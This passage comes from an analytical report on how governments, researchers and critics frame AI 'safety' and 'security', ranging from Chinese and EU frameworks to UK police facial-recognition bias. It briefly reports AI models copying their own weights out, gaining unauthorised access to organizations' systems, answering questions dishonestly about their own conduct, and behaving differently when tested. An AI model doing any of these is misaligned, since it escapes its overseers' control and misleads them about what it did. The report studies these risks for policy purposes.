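In the chapter, "safety" measures make a model less likely to cause harm, and "security" measures protect its weights from thieves and insiders. The drafters counted the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights out of the company. Nadella made a similar comparison more than a year later. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

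### What China counts as a security risk

China's main list of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework is non-binding guidance. Its Chinese title uses *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security.

The first edition separated risks in the technology from risks in its use. The technical risks included biased results, decisions that nobody can explain, and poisoned training data. The risks in use included cyberattacks, help with weapons, and the manipulation of public opinion. The committee also warned that AI might one day escape human control. The 2025 edition added a group of wider consequences, such as lost jobs and people's emotional dependence on chatbots.

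In February 2025 British ministers excluded bias from the work of the AI Security Institute, whereas the Chinese committee lists discrimination as an *anquan* risk. A broad idea of security can therefore include social harms. But it also lets officials treat unwelcome political speech as the same kind of danger as a cyberattack, a concern the China Media Project raised about Chinese standards.

### Counting the words around "safety"

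Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined whether European, American and Chinese officials mean the same thing by "safety". They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order of October 2023 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each place they built a *semantic network*, a map in which lines connect terms that tend to occur together, in four steps:

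1. They cleaned the texts and joined fixed phrases, so that "high risk" counted as one term.
2. They moved a window 15 terms wide through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together.
3. They kept the pairs that shared a window more often than chance would predict, with an exception for a few very common terms such as "AI".
4. They measured how many other terms each term was connected to, and how influential those neighbours were.

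The third step uses a score called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) the share that contain both x and y, then

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. Suppose "safety" is in 10 percent of windows, "health" is in 5 percent and both are in 2 percent. By chance, both would be in only 0.5 percent, so they appear together four times as often as expected, and the score is 2/5.64, or about 0.35.

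| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Closest neighbours of "safety" or *anquan* | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, evaluation |
| Most influential terms | Conformity assessment, notified bodies (which certify products) | Education, employment and finance | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They argue that international cooperation fails because governments regulate different things under the same name, and call this "structural incommensurability".

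The evidence is strongest for the EU, where 715 of the 975 windows containing "health" also contain "safety". Much of this overlap comes from the AI Act's repeated phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", but the repetition is itself decent evidence of what legislators want to protect.

The American result is much weaker, because "safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows. Guo and Zhang report exactly 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability", so each word seems to occur only once. The claim that American officials understand safety as an engineering property may therefore depend on a sentence or two. The only American document that Guo and Zhang name is Biden's order, which Trump revoked a year before their study came out.

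They describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that links technical matters to politics and society. Yet its connection score of 0.286 is the same as that of "safety" in the other two networks. The betweenness score of *anquan*, which measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, is only 0.05, compared with 0.29 for "algorithm".

Guo and Zhang analysed the Chinese texts in Chinese, so they didn't have to translate *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". But they compared *anquan*, which covers both ideas, with "safety" alone, so the Chinese count includes passages on cybersecurity and national security that the English count mostly leaves out. Comparing *anquan* with the two English words combined would have been fairer. As Guo and Zhang acknowledge, the study also measures what governments wrote, and enforcement may differ.

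The claim about cooperation is overstated. The EU and the United States, which supposedly regulate different things, agreed on testing practices through the international network in 2026. But China is not a member of that network, and it is easier to agree on how to run a test than on which results should keep a model off the market.

### The case for ordinary risk management

Officials within one government can also differ sharply. For *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and the press. They labelled passages with codes such as "adversary" and "regulation" and counted how often each appeared. Like Hobson and Corry, they separate threats from risks, and they associate threat language with exceptional measures and risk language with precautions.

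In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, 10.7 percent of the coded passages concerned militarization and 3.3 percent concerned regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6 percent concerned militarization and 20.3 percent concerned regulation. The commission's report also mentions China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute threat language to geopolitical rivalry and the missions of defence bodies. Regulators instead fit new dangers into existing rules. Scientists and technical experts mostly speak for humanity because the danger crosses borders, though Aschenbrenner is an exception. The party in power may also matter, but the study includes too few documents to show this.

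They recommend managing AI risks through conventional policy wherever possible. Threat language encourages governments to race one another, and it can be used to justify secrecy and divert resources from other needs. Many useful measures do not require it. For example, makers of medicines and aircraft already have to report on their products without anyone declaring an emergency.

This recommendation rests on theory and analogy. Counting words shows how people talked about AI, but not whether their policies worked. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also cite the reporting duties in Biden's order as an example of normal politics, which is awkward because the order imposed them through the Defense Production Act. An analyst who codes only the language will miss the use of such a power.

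They also concede that a security measure can help everyone. If the US government makes companies protect model weights from China, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal. Risk language can do harm too, by making people feel permanently insecure.

Comparing results would be a better test. The EU's code covers loss of control under ordinary legislation, while Trump's order, which appeals to national security, leaves it out. This supports the recommendation on coverage, but doesn't show that European rules make models behave better.

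### The Paris Call

Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The title of the French version, Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses only the word *sécurité*, although the opening sentence has separate words for "safe" and "secure". Someone who reads only the French title could easily think the document is narrower than it is.

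Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris declaration on the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

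*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. The absence of the two great powers matters more than the number of signatures if Sears is right about why appeals for humanity fail.

The declaration's signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on misuse and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The promise on outside testing is weaker, since it applies only "where appropriate". The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too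 weak.

The signatories called the risks global but wrote mainly as governments with populations to protect. They referred to "our nations" and to the safety of citizens, businesses and institutions, but never to humanity. Macron spoke of "our collective security". The referent object (what is to be protected) is therefore somewhere between a single state and the whole world.

### The UN's call for a global framework

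The UN still uses the word "safety". On 23 November 2026, it and the government of Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), member states could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

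The title of the summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, presents all of humanity as the referent object, or what must be protected. But many of its proposals concern individual countries, especially poorer ones that lack the computing power and expertise to test AI systems. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a country unable to understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. Her approach partly addresses Hobson and Corry's worry that a small security elite would speak for humanity, because it would give more governments the means to judge the danger for themselves.

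Guterres also described AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Concentrated power is a structural risk. The next day he raised AI at the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he warned of AI in nuclear command systems and of AI-driven falsehoods. But his model for holding companies to account was the regulation of aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He was asking for fairly ordinary rules to address a grave danger, much as Burnham did a week later when he proposed the Manchester Compact.

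Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. Raising concerns does not commit governments to a framework, though, and Guterres cannot compel member states to negotiate one. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them, including the two great powers that did not sign in Paris.

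## Objections from AI ethics and civil liberties

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and the laws of war also object to the security framing, mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. They argue that it hides harms AI already causes, removes legal protections and speeds up unsafe military uses. Some add that the industry's tests reassure the public more than they protect it. Several of these objections already applied to "AI safety" before governments replaced "safety" with "security".

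### Who checks for bias?

In February 2025, ministers excluded bias from the UK institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute agreed that protecting national security was an essential duty, but objected that the change could leave unaddressed "a whole range of harms" that the government had promised to tackle through the institute (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology.

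Kyle had replied that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a small scheme. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), it began in 2023 and provided just over £465,000 for new ways to address bias. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* says the grants lasted one year.

The government replies more broadly that existing regulators cover AI. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, but none dedicated to it. After three of them gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2026, the magazine reported that they needed more money and closer cooperation.

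Police searches of photographs are a good test of this reply because they are subject to equality law, data protection law and oversight by a police inspectorate. Officers use software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. In tests the ministry commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database.

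Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that when the person sought was not in the database, searches produced false matches for 5.5 percent of Black people, 4 percent of Asian people and 0.04 percent of white people. In 10,000 such searches for each group, that would mean 550, 400 and four false matches. The Home Office said the bias arose only in "a limited set of circumstances".

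Police chiefs had known since September 2024 that the facial recognition software was biased, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs raised the score a face had to reach before the software listed it, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

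Home Office ministers learned in October 2024 that a national police facial recognition system was biased, the minister Hanson (2025) told Parliament in *Biometrics*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found out more than a year later. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, that the ICO had heard only the week before. The ICO (2025) had audited two Welsh forces' use of facial recognition in August 2025. So when Kyle told Parliament in February 2025 that others were handling bias, the Home Office already knew about the bias in the police system, but the ICO did not.

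The UK institute might not have done better, because it tests frontier models and nobody had asked it to examine police software. The laboratory's test also worked, but afterwards the people who had the results did not share them with the regulator, and police chiefs prioritised investigative leads over fairness. A trained operator and an investigator must check every match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake.

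In March 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) report *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all police forces to test facial recognition routinely for bias, and reported that Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition cameras over possible bias. By August, the ICO had audited five forces and wanted significant improvements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (2026).

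The Equality and Human Rights Commission intervened in a court case about the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, brought the case with Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch after the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. Police stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court ruled in April that the force's policy was clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The claimants had not argued that the force broke its equality duty, so the ruling settles little about bias. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal would follow.

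In November the police inspectorate found that the photo-search software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. The Home Office had expected to start using a replacement in 2026, but forces will get it only from 2027.

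The claim that other regulators cover bias is therefore partly right. They acted once they knew about it, but they depended on the Home Office to tell them. None of this work replaced the bias tests of frontier models that the institute had planned in its founding paper.

### What a security exemption removes

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by government agencies or private contractors. Lawmakers justified this exclusion partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

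Suppose that cameras in a European railway station compare the faces of passing travellers with a watchlist. The rules depend on who is using the system and why:

| | Police enforcing the criminal law | Intelligence service acting only for national security |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | A short list, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes | No limit in the AI Act |
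| Approval | A court or independent authority, normally in advance | Whatever national law requires |
| Records | An assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, an entry in an EU database and notice to regulators | None under the AI Act |

The EU AI Act largely prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public, as Infosecurity Magazine says. According to Local Government Lawyer, the British equality commission told the High Court that the act treats police use as high risk. This is also correct, because the high-risk category covers the uses that remain legal.

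The cameras, the software and the chance of a false match are the same whether the police or an intelligence service runs the system. An intelligence service must still obey its country's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, but a traveller it misidentifies may never learn about the scan and so has little chance to complain. If the service passes the system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the EU AI Act then applies.

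American rules make a similar distinction. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and give people a way to appeal. It exempted AI that forms part of a national-security system, as Biden's instructions had in 2024. Biden had also issued a separate framework that banned some national-security uses of AI and required risk assessments for others, though officials could waive some requirements. Systems exempt from civilian rules may therefore still be subject to other rules, but often the agency checks its own compliance, out of public view.

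These exemptions predate most of the changes in vocabulary since 2024, and renaming the British institute did not create one. Calling something "security" does not always remove safeguards either. The Metropolitan Police's policy allows live cameras for "protective security operations", but officers must still assess whether each deployment is proportionate. Critics have a stronger case when they say that security language makes secrecy easier to defend, as it did when the White House withheld its testing framework.

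### Do security arguments lower safety standards?

The AI Now Institute's concern about the British renaming differed from Birtwistle's. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence, but warned that superficial checks could give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. Enemies might exploit weaknesses in the models or extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf wanted independent testing, insulated from industry partnerships.

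Two months later, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argued that talk of an AI arms race was lowering the standards that engineers had developed during the Cold War. Their argument runs as follows:

1. **Society decides how much risk to accept.** Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of everyday risks. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave the decision to others.
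2. **Engineers show that a particular system stays within the limit.** One common scale has four grades. At the lowest, a safety function may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than once in 10,000.
3. **Nobody has agreed such limits for AI.** Developers and AI safety organizations have filled the gap with their own.
4. **They use the old words in new ways.** A safety case used to argue that a system was safe enough for one purpose in one setting. AI developers apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number.
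5. **The race with China becomes a reason to hurry.** Officials see familiar terms and high scores on general tests, and may approve a system that nobody has shown to be fit for its military task.
6. **Lower standards spread.** Military standards influence civilian ones, so policing, energy and border control could suffer too.

Khlaaf and Myers West think this could leave the United States weaker against China, because U.S. forces would depend on systems that fail or that an enemy can compromise.

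The critics' examples come largely from press reports about Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages when identifying targets, although such models handled Arabic poorly. Another program estimated the number of civilians in an area from nearby phone signals, so it missed children without phones and anyone with a dead battery. Errors also build up when one program feeds another. If each of three independent stages were right 90 percent of the time, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

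The fourth step is persuasive, since a model's score on a general test is weak evidence of its accuracy in choosing targets. The fifth has less support. Khlaaf and Myers West show that developers use safety terms loosely and that advocates of a race want speed, but they do not identify a military limit that officials relaxed as a result. The examples from Gaza are not evidence of such a change, because Israel was not racing China.

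Later events have also weakened some of the paper's claims. It described claims about AI's autonomy as speculative and held that such models could not solve tasks unlike those in their training data. In the summer of 2026, models gained access to real organizations' systems without being told to. But those incidents also support the demand for tests in realistic conditions, because Mythos 5's answers to direct questions about the attack were better than its conduct during the long task.

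Those who want faster adoption reply that delay is dangerous too. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth argued that the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the risk of imperfectly aligned systems. Others propose judging AI against the people it would replace, who also make mistakes. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this comparison because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to test for unusual failures, but human error still matters. If a system reliably reduced civilian deaths, refusing to use it would also lead to deaths.

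Gikay (2026) similarly argues that a ban on police facial recognition would have kept the police from learning to use it safely and from gathering the evidence that good rules require. Gikay also points to more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year. Learning by doing suits policing better than targeting, because someone stopped by mistake can complain or sue. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argues that even the renamed British institute was too concerned with risk. The centre wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to promote good ways of using the technology.

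Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare because it doubted the technology's reliability, as Khlaaf and Myers West do. But the company set that limit in a contract, while Khlaaf and Myers West want the acceptable level of risk to be decided through public deliberation.

### Testing as a way to manage unease

Spelda and Stritecky's *Security practices in AI development* (2025) applies Bigo's work on security professionals to AI companies. It examines two routines, alignment training and *red teaming* (having testers try to make a model misbehave).

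In a common kind of alignment training, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer uses its scores as rewards to train the first model. The people may rank carelessly or come from only some social groups, and the second model may learn the wrong patterns from their rankings. Red teamers then look for remaining faults, and the developer trains the first model again on what they find.

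A company cannot guarantee that the model is safe, however often it repeats this cycle. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem to testing ordinary software. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no choices has 2⁵⁰ possible paths, more than a thousand trillion, so testers can try only a sample. They also cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's alignment.

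Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the routines serve partly to manage public unease about private companies building powerful AI. Companies acknowledge a danger, point to their work on it and keep developing products. Biden's 2023 executive order gave red teaming an official role, which Spelda and Stritecky treat as a sign that this way of managing unease had worked. They submitted the paper in August 2024, before either institute changed its name, so they were criticizing the language of safety.

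Testing can give useful evidence, though critics are right that it gives no guarantee. Medicine also relies on evidence that falls short of proof. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses of the same kind, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This estimate is limited to uses like those tested, but an attacker will look for unusual inputs, and a deceptive model may behave differently outside the test.

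The political part of the argument needs evidence that the routines reassured somebody, and one executive order is weak evidence. Tests can also cause alarm. The UK institute's directors drew on test results in their letter to the prime minister, which was unlikely to calm the public.

As remedies, Spelda and Stritecky propose involving a wider range of people and building small models for particular tasks, such as LinkedIn's model for matching candidates with vacancies. A narrow model is easier to test, and the regulator for its field could oversee it. But a more diverse team of testers can't try every input, and a small model used in hiring can discriminate. Small models also wouldn't remove the incentive to build large general ones.

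### Allies for different reasons

Birtwistle and the Center for AI Policy both criticized the British institute's narrower remit, but Birtwistle worried about bias and the Center for AI Policy about misaligned models. The institute largely stopped working on bias but kept studying misalignment, which gave people worried about superintelligence much of what they wanted. Misalignment fits a security remit more easily because security specialists can treat a deceptive model as an intruder, while a biased model need not be attacking anyone or evading any control.

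Sunak had said the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. But bias was already missing from the results it announced in May 2024, so dropping "safety" from its name withdrew a promise to examine bias more than it ended an established programme.

Khlaaf and Myers West blame AI safety organizations as well as companies. They argue that speculation about existential risk helps AI developers take over decisions that belong to the public, and supports an arms race. Many people who fear superintelligence also oppose a race and want independent testing, but they disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about what to do when a danger has no track record. Safety engineers can use tests and past faults to estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has such data on superhuman AI. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore want to keep claims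 about superhuman AI out of safety assessments. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for acting before there is a record, because people might not be able to recover from a first failure.

This disagreement affects what each side would accept. A targeting system that met strict limits on error and complied with the laws of war would answer many of Khlaaf and Myers West's objections, but it would not reassure someone whose main fear is that the system's developer is automating AI research. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's targeting systems and police databases in use.

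### Surveillance and concentrated power

Both groups fear that AI will give a few people power that others cannot check, a structural risk that can grow without anyone planning it. Wilding and Boffey report that police made more than half a million searches of the custody photographs between 2018 and 2024. Police now make 25,000 searches a month, a rate of 300,000 a year. Inspectors also found that the police had kept custody images they should have deleted.

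Live facial recognition cameras are spreading too. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. A pilot in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Many people would approve of those arrests, and of each new camera that made others possible. But together the cameras make it easier for the state to find people in public, and replacing one minister or police chief would do little to change that. A later government could use the cameras against protesters, and Carlo told the High Court that they might already discourage people from protesting.

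Measures to secure frontier models can also concentrate power. Keeping weights secret, limiting early access to trusted partners and choosing suppliers with security clearance are reasonable defences against theft or attack, but they reduce the number of people who can use the strongest models or find out what those models do.

Khlaaf and Myers West also describe how software makers gain influence over government when officials hand decisions to their software. Their example is Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, where the promise that AI could run much of the federal government helped discredit experienced civil servants. Automation also removes an informal check on surveillance. A government that wants to read everyone's messages needs a large staff, some of whom may refuse or tell a journalist, but AI could do much of the reading with few people.

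On 4 November 2026 the Home Office proposed an independent watchdog for police technology, compulsory independent testing for bias and a specific law on facial recognition. In serious cases the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the watchdog would take over the functions of existing oversight posts. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* notes that one of these posts, biometrics commissioner, had been vacant for almost a year before November 2025.

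The proposal followed a public consultation and would regulate a powerful security tool through ordinary legislation, which is close to what Wæver meant by "more politics". However, the government had funded the extra vans before it proposed the law.
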